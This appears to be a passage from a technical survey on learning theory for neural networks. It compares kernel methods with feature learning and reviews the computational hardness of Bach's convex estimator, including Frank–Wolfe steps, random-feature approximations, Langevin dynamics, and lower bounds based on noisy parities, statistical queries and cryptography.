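Architecture has a large effect on which method wins. In a large set of experiments, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* that kernels outperform fully connected networks of finite width but do worse than convolutional ones. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports a similar pattern. Lazy training did better for most fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, while feature learning tended to do better for convolutional networks. One exception was a fully connected network that did better with feature learning on MNIST images reduced to their ten leading principal components. Under the spiked model, a kernel should do very well on such inputs, so a low effective dimension doesn't guarantee that the kernel wins.

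The number of examples matters too. Göring, London and colleagues (2025) found in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* that a convolutional network and its neural tangent kernel had similar errors on CIFAR-10 up to about 10,000 images. On two artificial targets with evenly spread inputs, the network's error was orders of magnitude lower after about 1,000 examples. On one of these targets, a sum of eight products of up to seven signs chosen from 30, a network trained on 20,000 examples reached a test loss of 2 × 10⁻⁷. There are 2,035,800 products of seven signs out of 30, so by the dimension argument a rotation-invariant kernel captures at most 1 percent of the seventh-degree term with that much data, and its expected squared error is at least 0.99.

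Feature learning can also hurt when data are scarce. On two classes of CIFAR-10, *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) finds a small range of sample sizes where the lazy kernel does better because feature learning overfits. Göring and colleagues add that a large change in the features isn't evidence that they are good. On CIFAR-10, their measure of how far the tangent kernel moved during training didn't distinguish a network trained on the true labels from one trained on shuffled labels.

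Recent measurements outside image classification show larger gaps. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) compares kernel regression with a trained network at predicting the critical temperatures of materials. Regression with the tangent kernel at the random starting weights had errors about four to ten times those of the trained network. With the kernel computed after training, the errors were within about 6 percent of the network's.

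*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel with a feature learner at inferring a single-index function from examples in the input. With 1.2 million training samples, the kernel had a lower memorisation error than the feature learner (0.037 compared with 0.046). But increasing the samples from 36,864 to 1.2 million barely changed the kernel's generalisation error, which ended at 0.657, while the feature learner's fell from 0.421 to 0.354.

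*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) presents a model in which feature learning makes the error fall at a faster rate than a fixed kernel does only if the target lies outside the function space of the starting kernel. The predicted rates matched experiments on MNIST well, but on CIFAR-5M, a set of several million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, nonlinear networks showed effects beyond the model's predictions after enough training.

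The tangent kernel may also poorly approximate the network it comes from. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) added a layer to a network and updated the kernel to match, and the network's prediction error didn't change in the same way as the kernel's.

Part of the remaining gap on photographs comes from the amount of computation kernels need. Practitioners routinely train networks on altered copies of each image, and with flipped, cropped and partly masked copies, the ten-layer network of Shankar and colleagues reached 96.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They had enough computing power to give the kernel only flipped copies, and it reached 89.8 percent. Their largest kernel matrices took about 1,000 hours of GPU time, and 100 altered copies of each image would make a matrix 10,000 times larger. They left open whether better kernels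 and more efficient computation could close the gap.

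## Which step of these results could nobody compute?

In 2022, Abbe and colleagues wrote that the works proving an advantage of neural networks over linear methods on sparse functions "do not provide tractable algorithms". In each, a different step is missing an algorithm. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that a network with good weights exists, but they choose the weights using the signal directions, which a learner doesn't know. Schmidt-Hieber's result requires a sparse network whose training error is close to the smallest possible (a small Δ_n), but he gives no procedure proven to find one. Bach comes closest to an algorithm. His estimator solves a convex problem, and a standard method gets near the solution in a moderate number of steps, but each step requires finding the best neuron among all possible ones, and he gives no tractable way to do that.

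### Adding one neuron at a time

Bach's problem is to find the measure μ of output weights that minimises the average loss subject to γ₁(f) ≤ δ. The network's output is linear in μ, so with a convex loss the problem is convex and every local minimum is a global minimum. However, μ consists of infinitely many output weights, and no computer can update them all.

The conditional gradient method, or Frank–Wolfe method, avoids this by adding one neuron at a time. Suppose the loss is the squared error and the current function is f_t, with residuals g_i = y_i − f_t(x_i). The method looks for the function h with γ₁(h) ≤ δ that correlates best with the residuals, meaning that (1/n)(g₁h(x₁) + … + g_nh(x_n)) is as large as possible. As in the complexity calculation, one neuron does as well as any mixture, so h can be a single neuron with output weight δ or −δ. To find it, we have to solve

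max over v of |(1/n)(g₁(⟨v, z₁⟩)₊ + … + g_n(⟨v, z_n⟩)₊)|,

where z_i is the input x_i with the constant R appended, and v combines the neuron's weights and threshold and has length 1/R. The method then moves part of the way towards h:

f_{t+1} = (1 − ρ_t) f_t + ρ_t h, with ρ_t = 2/(t+1).

Step t multiplies every earlier output weight by 1 − ρ_t and gives the new neuron the weight ρ_tδ or −ρ_tδ. After t steps, the training loss exceeds its minimum by at most the order of δ²/t. For the product of three signs, where δ = 23 is enough under the ℓ1 convention, Bach's bound guarantees a training loss within 0.1 of the minimum after about 85,000 steps, regardless of the number of inputs.

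The same target shows why a single step can be hard. If the method starts from f = 0, the first residuals are the labels x₁x₂x₃. The neuron (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)₊/4 equals 1/2 when all three signs are +1, which happens one time in eight, and 0 otherwise, so its correlation with the labels is 1/16. A neuron that ignores one of the three signs has a correlation of exactly 0 with unlimited data, because the ignored sign makes the label +1 and −1 equally often. The Frank–Wolfe step is therefore hard for the same reason as the search over triples, where partly right guesses gave no information about the right triple.

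### Why the best neuron is hard to find

For the ReLU, finding the best neuron means comparing two convex bodies. Let t_i = |g_i| z_i. Since (u)₊ is the largest value of bu for b between 0 and 1, the sum of (⟨v, t_i⟩)₊ over the examples with positive residuals is the largest value of ⟨v, p⟩ over all points p = b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + … formed from these examples, with every b_i between 0 and 1. These points form a *zonotope*, a projection of a high-dimensional cube, and the sum measures how far it extends in the direction v. The examples with negative residuals give another zonotope, and the best neuron points in the direction where one zonotope extends furthest beyond the other. This largest difference is the Hausdorff distance between the two.

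We can find the best v exactly by brute force. Each v switches the neuron on for some examples, and once we fix which ones, the objective is linear in v and easy to maximise. We can therefore try every on-off pattern. With 1,000 examples, there are at most about a million patterns for two inputs and about 10^140 for 100 inputs.

Better exact algorithms can't remove this kind of growth. If all the residuals have the same sign, one zonotope shrinks to a point, and the task is to find the point of the other zonotope furthest from the origin. This special case, studied in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026), is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs d. Under a standard assumption, this means that the exponent of n in the running time of any exact algorithm keeps rising with d.

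Finding an approximately best neuron is also hard. Suppose the neurons are step functions, and half of 1,000 residuals are +1 and the other half −1. A neuron then acts as a linear classifier, and if it misclassifies a fraction e of the examples, the sum of its outputs times the residuals is 500(1 − 2e). Guruswami and Raghavendra proved in 2009 that it is NP-hard to distinguish data on which some linear classifier has an error of at most 1 percent from data on which every linear classifier has an error of at least 49 percent. The best sum is at least 490 in the first case and at most 10 in the second, so an algorithm that always found a neuron with at least a fortieth of the best sum could tell them apart. The theorem holds for any pair of error levels, however close to 0 and 50 percent, so Bach concludes that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best sum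 unless P = NP. A known reduction extends this to the ReLU.

The difficulty of this maximisation depends on the activation. For σ(u) = u², the quantity to maximise is g₁⟨v, z₁⟩² + … + g_n⟨v, z_n⟩², and the best v is an eigenvector of g₁z₁z₁ᵀ + … + g_nz_nz_nᵀ, which a computer can find quickly. But a two-layer network with this activation can represent only quadratic functions.

The hard examples in these proofs are specially constructed sets of points, so finding the best neuron could still be easy when the inputs are random and well behaved.

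### Settling for a good enough neuron

Bach's method can work with an approximately best neuron. Suppose an algorithm always returns a neuron whose correlation with the residuals is at least 1/κ of the best. A modified Frank–Wolfe method then reaches a loss no higher than that of the best function with γ₁ ≤ δ/κ. Running it with κδ in place of δ restores the original guarantee, but multiplies the bound on the estimation error by κ. With κ = 100, reaching the same bound takes 10,000 times as many examples, though the bound still shrinks at the same rate as examples are added. The hardness of constant-factor approximation matters so much because such an approximation would be enough to keep that rate.

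Bach then proposed a weaker condition. The learner doesn't have to output a ReLU network, so we can replace the set of neurons with a larger set of features, provided that it has three properties:

- It contains every neuron. The norm it defines is then never larger than γ₁, so the bounds on the approximation error carry over.
- A polynomial-time algorithm can compute the largest correlation between a feature and any given residuals.
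- If the residuals are pure noise, this largest correlation is at most of order R/√n for features of unit norm, as it is for neurons.

The last property makes the condition weaker. A constant-factor algorithm must do well on every list of residuals, but here only random lists matter, because the Rademacher complexity depends only on those.

Semidefinite programming was a natural way to look for such features. Bach replaced the vector v with the matrix V = vvᵀ, which has trace 1, no negative eigenvalues and rank 1. Only the rank condition makes the set of such matrices non-convex. Dropping it gives a larger, convex set, and a computer can maximise over this set in polynomial time. The larger set contains every neuron, so it has the first two properties.

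The relaxation fails because the features in its larger set can correlate too strongly with noise. Bach could show little about these features except that they are Lipschitz functions of the input. Lipschitz functions in general can reach a correlation with noise of order n^(−1/d) for d > 2. With d = 100, halving this correlation takes 2^100, or about 10^30, times as many examples. For neurons, four times as many are enough. When Bach computed the relaxation on random residuals, the correlation did shrink too slowly. A tighter version with n + d dimensions and another based on the signs of ⟨v, z_i⟩ did no better.

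He also considered replacing each zonotope with an ellipsoid, since the distance between two ellipsoids can be computed in polynomial time. An ellipsoid approximates a zonotope to within a factor of about √d. But the two zonotopes can be large and nearly coincide, and then an error of this size hides the small overhang the method must find.

Bach left open whether any set of features meets all three conditions.

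### Drawing neurons at random

Another shortcut is to fit N random features with the total absolute output weight as the penalty, instead of the sum of squares. This is a finite convex problem, and its solution approaches Bach's estimator as N grows. The trouble is how large N has to be. If the target depends on one direction, the network needs neurons that point close to it. Measure closeness by the correlation between two directions, which is the cosine of the angle between them. In d dimensions, the probability that a random direction has a correlation of at least t with a given one is about

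(1 − t²)^((d−1)/2) / (t√(2πd)).

With 10 inputs, the chance that a random neuron's direction has a cosine of at least 0.9 with the target neuron's is about 1 in 12,500, so a computer can easily draw enough neurons to find a good one. With 100 inputs the chance is about 10^(−37), and no computer could draw the 10^37 neurons needed to expect even one. Combining many badly aligned neurons doesn't help enough either. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that, for d inputs, no fixed power of d random neurons is enough to fit a typical single neuron.

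Celentano, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Minimum complexity interpolation in random features models*, asked whether random neurons would work with a different penalty. Let a(w) be the density of the output weights relative to the distribution the neurons are drawn from. They penalise the average of |a(w)|^p for a power p between 1 and 2. Setting p = 2 gives a kernel method and p = 1 gives the variation norm of F1, so intermediate powers might combine the speed of kernels with some of the adaptivity of F1.

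For powers other than 2, the solution is no longer a combination of n functions known in advance, as it is for kernel methods. But for p > 1 the problem has an equivalent form with only n unknowns, λ₁, …, λ_n. We maximise

λ₁y₁ + … + λ_ny_n − (1/Q) · (average over w of |c(w)|^Q),

where c(w) = λ₁σ(⟨w, x₁⟩) + … + λ_nσ(⟨w, x_n⟩) and Q = p/(p − 1). Only the average still involves infinitely many neurons, and a random sample of neurons can estimate it. The solution gives the neuron w an output weight of size |c(w)|^(Q−1).

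For p near 1, the power Q is large, and a few rare neurons with the largest |c(w)| dominate the average. A random sample will probably miss them. In the limit p = 1, the average becomes the condition that no neuron has |c(w)| above 1. Checking this condition requires finding the neuron with the largest |c(w)|, which is Bach's hard step again.

Celentano and colleagues prove, under conditions on the distribution of the neurons' outputs, that N random neurons give nearly the same predictions as infinitely many once N is much larger than both (n log n)² and (n log n)^((Q+1)/2). For every fixed p > 1, the required N is polynomial in n. A single neuron on 100 inputs is an example of a sparse function. A network can imitate it by spreading a total output weight of 1 evenly over all neurons whose correlation with it is at least 0.9. This network's norm is 10^(37/Q), and the bounds on the estimation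 error grow with the norm. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Power p | Norm of the imitation, d = 100 | Random neurons in the bound, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 10^18 | 10^6 |
| 1.5 | 2 × 10^12 | 10^6 |
| 1.1 | 2,300 | 10^18 |
| 1.01 | 2.3 | 10^153 |

The powers that are easy to compute with have enormous norms, and the powers with small norms need far too many neurons. Celentano and colleagues point out that the upper bound on N isn't optimal. At p = 2, for example, about n log n neurons are often enough. But they also prove that the difficulty at p = 1 isn't just a result of a loose bound.

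Their hardness theorem concerns the smallest variation norm of a network that fits n given labels. Computing it to an accuracy of n^(−C), for some constant C, is NP-hard under a randomised reduction. The theorem is for a ReLU cut off at 1, and the proof works as follows:

1. Let K be the set of all label vectors that networks with a total output weight of at most 1 can produce. An algorithm that computes the smallest norm can tell whether a given vector lies in K.
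2. A known randomised algorithm can maximise any linear function over a convex set by asking polynomially many questions of this kind.
3. A linear function on K reaches its maximum at a single neuron, so the maximisation finds the best neuron. For suitable data, this is the problem of finding the best linear classifier, which is NP-hard.

Bach's hardness result concerns one step of one algorithm, so another algorithm might have avoided that step. Celentano and colleagues show that the convex problem is hard for any algorithm. Like Bach's result, their theorem relies on specially constructed data, and it doesn't rule out a different, efficiently computable estimator with equally good sample complexity.

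### Letting the neurons move

In practice, people start with random neurons and train all the weights by gradient descent, rather than searching for the best neuron or freezing random ones. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, studied this kind of training on Bach's convex problem as the number of neurons goes to infinity and the step size to zero. In this limit, the network is described by a distribution over neurons that changes continuously during training. They prove that if the distribution converges, its limit is a global minimum.

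The proof uses the fact that, with a penalty on the output weights, a distribution over neurons solves the convex problem exactly when changing its neurons can't improve the loss and no neuron outside it correlates with the residuals strongly enough to outweigh its penalty. A finite network can get stuck because gradient descent only moves the neurons it already has, and a useful neuron may be far from all of them. At infinite width, the starting neurons can cover every direction, and Chizat and Bach show that gradient flow preserves this coverage in the sense the proof needs. If the flow settled at a point where some missing neuron would reduce the loss, the network would contain neurons near the missing one with tiny weights. A ReLU neuron with a trainable output weight grows at a rate proportional to its size, so these neurons would grow exponentially and carry the flow away from that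 point.

The infinite network therefore performs Bach's search for the best neuron by having some neurons everywhere from the start. The theorem gives no bound on how many neurons or how much time a finite network needs. It also assumes a technical regularity condition and that the flow converges, which Chizat and Bach could not prove in general. For the ReLU, they had to rewrite the weights as signed squares, because otherwise the gradient jumps.

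Their experiments were more encouraging than the theorem. On a small problem whose labels came from a ReLU network with 4 neurons, gradient descent failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and 100. On several synthetic problems, it succeeded with slightly more neurons than the target had, whereas a method that fits only the output weights of fixed neurons needs exponentially many. These targets were small ReLU networks or sums of a few spikes, so the experiments don't test functions like the product of signs, where partly correct neurons have no correlation with the label.

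### Adding noise

Adding random noise to gradient descent makes it possible to prove a convergence rate. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* (2019) connects noisy gradient descent on a wide network to its infinite-width limit, the *mean-field Langevin dynamics*. After each gradient step, every neuron takes a small random step with variance proportional to 1/β. A penalty on the squared weights keeps the neurons from drifting away.

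In the long run, the density of neurons at w is proportional to exp(−βV(w)), where V(w) is the penalty minus a multiple of the neuron's correlation with the residuals. This is a soft version of the Frank–Wolfe step, since neurons that correlate well with the residuals become exponentially more common. The noise moves neurons into new directions, so the initial neurons don't have to cover every direction.

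The noise must be weak enough for neurons to gather near the right direction. With d = 100 inputs, directions with a correlation of 0.9 or more to the right one make up only 10^(−37) of all directions. To offset this, exp(β × gain) must be about 10^37, where the gain is the difference in V. So β times the gain must be about 85, and this number grows in proportion to d. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (2023) likewise notes that β may have to be at least proportional to d before the dynamics reaches a low loss. But with noise this weak, a neuron in a poor local optimum can take time exponential in β to escape.

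*Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu, 2024) works out how many samples and how much computation a finite network needs when trained in discrete steps. The target functions depend on k directions of the input, with k fixed, and the link function is Lipschitz on the typical range of its inputs. The neurons use a smooth, bounded version of the ReLU, and their output weights stay fixed at +1 or −1. The result depends on an effective dimension, which is the total variance of the input divided by the average variance along the k hidden directions. If the variance is the same in every direction, the effective dimension equals the input dimension d.

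The number of examples needed is proportional to the effective dimension, up to logarithms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Bach's bound requires d^((k+3)/2) examples, or about 30 million for d = 1000 and k = 2, compared with about a thousand here. Part of the improvement comes from a sharper estimate of the size of the input's projection onto the hidden directions. Bach allows the projection to grow like √d, but if the inputs have mean zero and similar variances in all directions, its typical size doesn't depend on d.

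Both the number of neurons and the number of steps grow exponentially with the effective dimension, which makes the computation infeasible even in favourable cases. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, and the variance along one hidden direction is 100 times as large as along the others. The effective dimension is then about 100, and e^100 is about 3 × 10^43. The computation becomes nearly polynomial only if the effective dimension is as small as a power of log d, as when the variances fall off quickly and the target depends mainly on the directions with the most variance. The method adapts to such inputs without having their structure specified in advance, while a fixed grid of neurons always takes time exponential in d.

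Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the dynamics converges in polynomial time. If the neurons can move only on a sphere, its curvature helps the noise spread them. At infinite width, the dynamics then converges this fast when the target is a network whose neurons are spread widely over all directions. They note that this condition rules out functions of a fixed number of directions, including sparse functions, because the neurons have to concentrate to fit them. They prove the guarantee in continuous time and expect a finite network to behave similarly.

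Without noise, the difficulty is showing that a finite network stays close to the infinite one. Small differences between the two can grow exponentially during training, so a general argument needs a width exponential in the training time. With a width polynomial in d, it covers only a time of order log d. This is probably too short for many interesting targets, and *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) describes what such networks learn with polynomial computation beyond it as "largely unknown". The paper gives conditions under which a polynomial width is enough for a polynomial training time. One is that the loss is strongly convex for a neuron already close to one of the target's neurons, so small differences shrink again. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* proves that, for a particular family of targets, gradient descent without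 added noise reaches a low loss with polynomial width, samples and time.

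## Is an efficient algorithm impossible, or only unknown?

Nobody has proved that polynomial-time algorithms can't match Bach's guarantee. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a computer could find a nearly best-fitting network of any given size in polynomial time. The NP-hardness of finding the best neuron doesn't settle the question, because a learner may not need the best neuron. Researchers therefore look for reductions showing that a fast learner would also solve some problem that people believe to be hard. They also prove lower bounds for algorithms that use the data only in restricted ways.

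### A fast version of Bach's estimator would learn noisy parities

Computer scientists call the product of k signs a *parity*, because it depends only on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. In the noisy version, each label equals the product with some fixed probability above 1/2 and has the wrong sign otherwise. Goel, Klivans and Koehler (2020), in *From Boltzmann Machines to Neural Networks and Back Again*, state the usual conjecture that when k is much smaller than d, every algorithm needs time d^(ck), for some constant c > 0, just to tell noisy parity labels from coin flips. The fastest algorithm they cite takes time about d^(0.8k). According to Barak and colleagues, people believe the problem stays this hard even if the share of wrong labels shrinks to zero as d grows.

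Telling labels computed from the product apart from coin flips is as hard as finding the k hidden positions. If we delete an input that belongs to the product, the remaining inputs contain no information about the labels, so the labels look like coin flips. An algorithm that can tell the two cases apart can therefore find the positions by deleting one input at a time.

Parities have a small variation norm. A parity, like the product of three signs earlier, is a zigzag function of the sum of its k signs, so k ReLU neurons and a constant can represent it. Under Bach's ℓ1 convention, the norm is of order k², and for k = 10 it is at most 281.

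The number of examples Bach's bound requires grows like the squared norm times log d, or k⁴ log d. Suppose d = 1000, k = 10 and 10 percent of the labels are wrong, and take |y − f(x)| as the loss. The parity has an average loss of 0.2, so about 780 million examples guarantee that Bach's estimator has an expected loss of at most 0.5. If the labels were coin flips, no function could have an expected loss below 1, because |1 − f(x)| + |−1 − f(x)| is always at least 2. We can therefore distinguish noisy parity labels from coin flips by fitting the estimator on one data set and measuring its loss on another.

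Suppose some algorithm achieved Bach's guarantee in time (nd)^a, for a fixed a. With n of order k⁴ log d, it would learn noisy parities in time d^a, up to factors polynomial in k and log d. But under the conjecture, the exponent of d needed to learn noisy parities grows with k. So if the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm has Bach's guarantee. This includes algorithms whose output isn't a neural network, since the argument uses only the loss.

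Goel and colleagues published a reduction of this kind for two-layer tanh networks. They build the parity from the Taylor series of tanh, which contains the product x₁x₂⋯x_k with a tiny coefficient. Making up for that coefficient takes a total output weight W of k^(O(k)). They conclude that when the inner weights have a bounded ℓ1 norm, any algorithm needs time d^Ω(log(W/ε)/log log(W/ε)) to reach error ε, however many examples it has.

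They also give an algorithm that nearly matches this bound. It uses every product of at most D inputs as a feature, where D is of order log(W/ε), and fits the weights with an ℓ1 constraint. Its running time, d^(O(D)), grows slightly faster than any polynomial in d and W/ε. The conjectured running time is longer for ReLU networks, because a zigzag needs a norm of only about 3k². For a norm of δ, it is d to a power of order √δ instead of roughly log δ.

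The same example bears on Bach's open question of whether some larger set of features could contain every neuron, allow a fast search, and still correlate only weakly with noise. He knew that hardness results for step functions ruled out any larger set of predictors with a constant-factor guarantee, but he hoped the weaker condition on noise would be easier to meet.

Suppose such a set of features exists, and let the inputs be n lists of d random signs. If the labels are coin flips, the largest correlation between a feature and the labels is at most of order √(d/n). If the labels come from a parity and 10 percent are wrong, the parity has a correlation of about 0.8 with them. In the Euclidean version of the norm, the parity is a combination of unit-length neurons with total weight at most 3k^(3/2). These neurons all belong to the set, so at least one feature has a correlation of at least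 0.8/(3k^(3/2)) with the labels. Once n is well above k³d, this exceeds the bound for coin-flip labels, and a single fast search over the features would tell the two cases apart in polynomial time. So if the conjecture about noisy parities is true, the answer to Bach's question is no.

### Algorithms that use only averages

Some lower bounds need no conjecture, but they apply only to *statistical query* algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, receives the average of q to within an error of τ, and then chooses its next function. It never receives individual examples. With real data, estimating one average this precisely takes about 1/τ² examples. Gradient descent roughly fits this description if it uses fresh examples at every step, because a gradient is an average over examples.

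For parities, the proof uses Bessel's inequality, as the bound for linear methods did. With labels of 1 and −1, we can write any query as q(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x), where b has values between −1 and 1. Only the second term depends on the hidden set of positions S, and its average is ⟨b, φ_S⟩, where φ_S is the parity of S. The squares of these averages over all possible sets add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² sets have an average larger than τ in absolute value. For every other set, the average of a(x) is an acceptable answer to the query, and it is also the exact answer when the labels are coin flips. Each query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² sets.

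With N possible sets, the algorithm needs on the order of Nτ² queries. For ten signs out of 1,000 and a million examples per query, that is about 2.6 × 10^17 queries. This bound doesn't depend on how much computation the algorithm does between queries, so it would hold even if P = NP.

*Correlational* statistical query algorithms can use the labels only through averages of the label times a function of the input. Gradient descent on the squared loss fits this restriction because the label y appears in the gradient only in the product y∇f(x). For labels with two values, the restriction hardly matters, since every function of such a label is linear in it. For real-valued labels, it excludes useful methods such as squaring the labels first.

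Query bounds describe the hardest member of a class, so a particular algorithm can still find a particular parity easily. For example, a program that always begins by testing the product of the first ten inputs finds that parity with one query. The bounds therefore don't explain why gradient descent fails on one fixed parity, such as the product of all the inputs, as Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. They prove that for any fixed parity above a minimal size, training a two-layer ReLU network by gradient descent with small random perturbations produces nothing useful.

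Gaussian elimination shows that query bounds can also be too pessimistic. It needs slightly more than 1,000 noiseless examples to learn the parity of any subset of 1,000 signs, but the query bound is of order 2^1000·τ² because there are 2^1000 possible subsets. The bound doesn't apply to elimination because elimination combines the exact labels of individual examples, which averages can't replace.

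Noise in the labels removes this advantage. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong, a random batch of 1,000 labels has no errors about once in 23,000 tries, so we could still draw batches until elimination succeeds. If 10 percent are wrong, the chance of an error-free batch is about 10^(−46). The conjecture about noisy parities goes beyond the query bound, because it also holds that no other method is efficient where elimination fails.

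### Low-degree polynomials

The number of queries is a rough measure of running time. To estimate how many examples an efficient algorithm needs, researchers often use the *low-degree polynomial* framework. It covers algorithms that compute a polynomial whose variables are all the input coordinates and labels in the data set. The degree is allowed to grow roughly like the logarithm of the problem size. Many standard methods, such as finding the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the data, behave much like such polynomials.

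For example, suppose the inputs lie on the sphere with d = 1000, and the labels are 1 or −1 and don't correlate with any polynomial of degree 1 or 2, but have correlation c with some polynomial of degree 3. The purely cubic functions on the sphere form a space of 167,166,000 dimensions. Let K(x, x′) be the sum of φ(x)φ(x′) over an orthonormal basis of this space. This kernel depends only on ⟨x, x′⟩, so it is quick to compute. The test adds up y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j) over all pairs of examples.

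If the labels are coin flips, each term has an average of 0 and a variance of 167,166,000. If the labels depend on the inputs as described, the average is c². There are about n²/2 pairs, so the total stands out from chance once n is well above

√(2 × 167,166,000)/c² ≈ 18,000/c².

The test is a polynomial of degree 8 in the data, with degree 3 in each of the two inputs and degree 1 in each of the two labels. Searching over all directions takes exponential time but needs only on the order of d = 1000 examples.

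*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* gives matching lower bounds for every degree. If the label first carries information about the hidden directions at degree l, low-degree polynomials need about d^(l/2) examples and statistical query algorithms need about d^l queries, both divided by the strength of the signal. When several degrees carry some signal, the degree that needs the fewest examples can differ from the one that needs the least time, and the bounds then suggest that no single algorithm minimizes both.

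The proofs of both bounds cover only restricted classes of algorithms. The extension to all polynomial-time algorithms is a conjecture, and it fails for noiseless parities, because Gaussian elimination learns them in polynomial time and isn't a low-degree polynomial.

*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) describes most functions of one direction that are hard in this sense as fine-tuned, meaning that a small change to the function often makes it easy. The paper names parity-like problems as the notable exception.

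### Networks on Gaussian inputs

The parity argument uses inputs made of random signs. Real inputs are often smoother, as Gaussian inputs are, but whether Gaussian inputs make networks easy to learn depends on the network and the labels.

Correlational methods fail even without noise. Take the function

f(x) = |x₁| − |x₁ + x₂|/√2 + |x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|/√2.

The function f is a sum of eight ReLU neurons, because |t| = (t)₊ + (−t)₊. Their weight vectors point in eight evenly spaced directions in the plane, with alternating signs. On Gaussian inputs, these signs cancel every component of degree 3 or less, so f correlates with no polynomial of those degrees. If we replace x₁ and x₂ by projections onto two unknown perpendicular directions in 1,000 dimensions, a correlational method has to look for a signal in the space of degree-4 polynomials, which has about 4 × 10^10 dimensions. With more neurons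 arranged in the same way, we can make the lowest degree at which f has a signal as high as we like.

Goel and Diakonikolas, each with different co-authors, proved general bounds of this type in 2020. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) summarises them as showing that no correlational method can learn every such network in polynomial time once the number of neurons grows with d, however slowly.

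The eight-neuron function is still easy for a different method, which weights each matrix xxᵀ − I by the squared label y² and averages over the examples. With unlimited data, this average is zero in every direction perpendicular to the hidden plane, and within the plane it equals the identity scaled by the average of y². Its two leading eigenvectors therefore span the plane, and a number of examples roughly proportional to d is enough to estimate them. The method isn't correlational, because it squares the labels.

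To exclude such methods too, researchers rely on assumptions from cryptography. The most common is that no fast algorithm exists for *learning with errors*, the problem of solving linear equations modulo a whole number when every right-hand side has a small random error. Such an algorithm would make several encryption schemes insecure. The table lists the main results for Gaussian inputs. For each target, a fast learning algorithm would contradict the assumption in the last column.

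| Target | Labels | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One ReLU neuron | Arbitrary but bounded | Learning with errors takes nearly exponential time |
| One hidden layer, somewhat more than √(d log d) neurons | Small Gaussian noise | Short vectors in lattices are hard to approximate, even for quantum computers |
| Two hidden layers, polynomially many neurons | Exact | Learning with rounding is hard |
| Three hidden layers, polynomially many neurons | Exact | A certain simple type of pseudorandom generator exists |

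The second row is a result by Li and colleagues, who start from a continuous version of learning with errors. The learner receives Gaussian inputs x and, for each, the fractional part of γ⟨w, x⟩ plus a little noise, where w is a hidden direction and γ is at least 2√d. A zigzag function turns this fractional part into a label that a ReLU network can reproduce. For d = 1000, γ is about 63, and ⟨w, x⟩ rarely leaves the range from −4 to 4, so the zigzag has about 500 teeth in that range and needs about 1,000 neurons. If an algorithm could predict these labels even slightly better than a constant does, a quantum computer could approximate the shortest vectors in a lattice.

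Parities and this target are hard for similar reasons, since both are rapidly oscillating functions of one projection. The oscillation increases the variation norm only modestly. In the Euclidean version, the norm grows like d^(3/2), so Bach's bound requires about d³ examples, up to logarithms. A polynomial-time algorithm with Bach's guarantee would therefore contradict the lattice assumption, even if it worked only on Gaussian inputs.

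Song, Zadik and Bruna had obtained a similar result in 2021, but an adversary chose the small errors in their labels. Li and colleagues removed the adversary by adding a little Gaussian noise, which hides the original errors. The noise is essential to the hardness, as it is for parities. Song and colleagues can learn a single cosine neuron from exact labels in polynomial time, using a lattice algorithm from 1982. Li and colleagues leave open whether some method equally sensitive to noise could learn two-layer ReLU networks when the noise is exponentially small.

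Networks with more layers can be hard to learn even without noise. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, show that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network of polynomial size can compute any parity of bits. An additional layer adapts the construction to Gaussian inputs, so a learner for two-hidden-layer networks would also learn parities. This gives a lower bound for algorithms that use any kind of statistical query, but it doesn't rule out methods like Gaussian elimination, because the labels are exact. For a bound on all polynomial-time algorithms, they instead use *learning with rounding*, a problem in which the right-hand sides of the equations have no random errors but are rounded, which prevents elimination from working. Daniely and Vardi had earlier proved the result for three hidden layers.

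The first row, from *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (2023), concerns a learner that must do nearly as well as the best single ReLU neuron when the labels don't come from a neuron. Getting within ε of the best neuron's error requires time d^(poly(1/ε)), where poly(1/ε) is a fixed power of 1/ε. This is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but the exponent grows as ε shrinks. Bach's estimator gives this type of guarantee for arbitrary labels from a number of examples polynomial in d and 1/ε, so under this assumption too, it can't be computed in time polynomial in both.

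### Networks that efficient algorithms can learn

The lower bounds do not rule out efficient algorithms for smaller classes of networks. For two-layer networks with k neurons, positive and negative weights, and no bias terms, the fastest known algorithm for Gaussian inputs takes time (dk/ε)^(O(k)), which is polynomial for any fixed k. If the learner can choose the inputs, a known algorithm runs in time polynomial in k as well, even when the neurons have bias terms.

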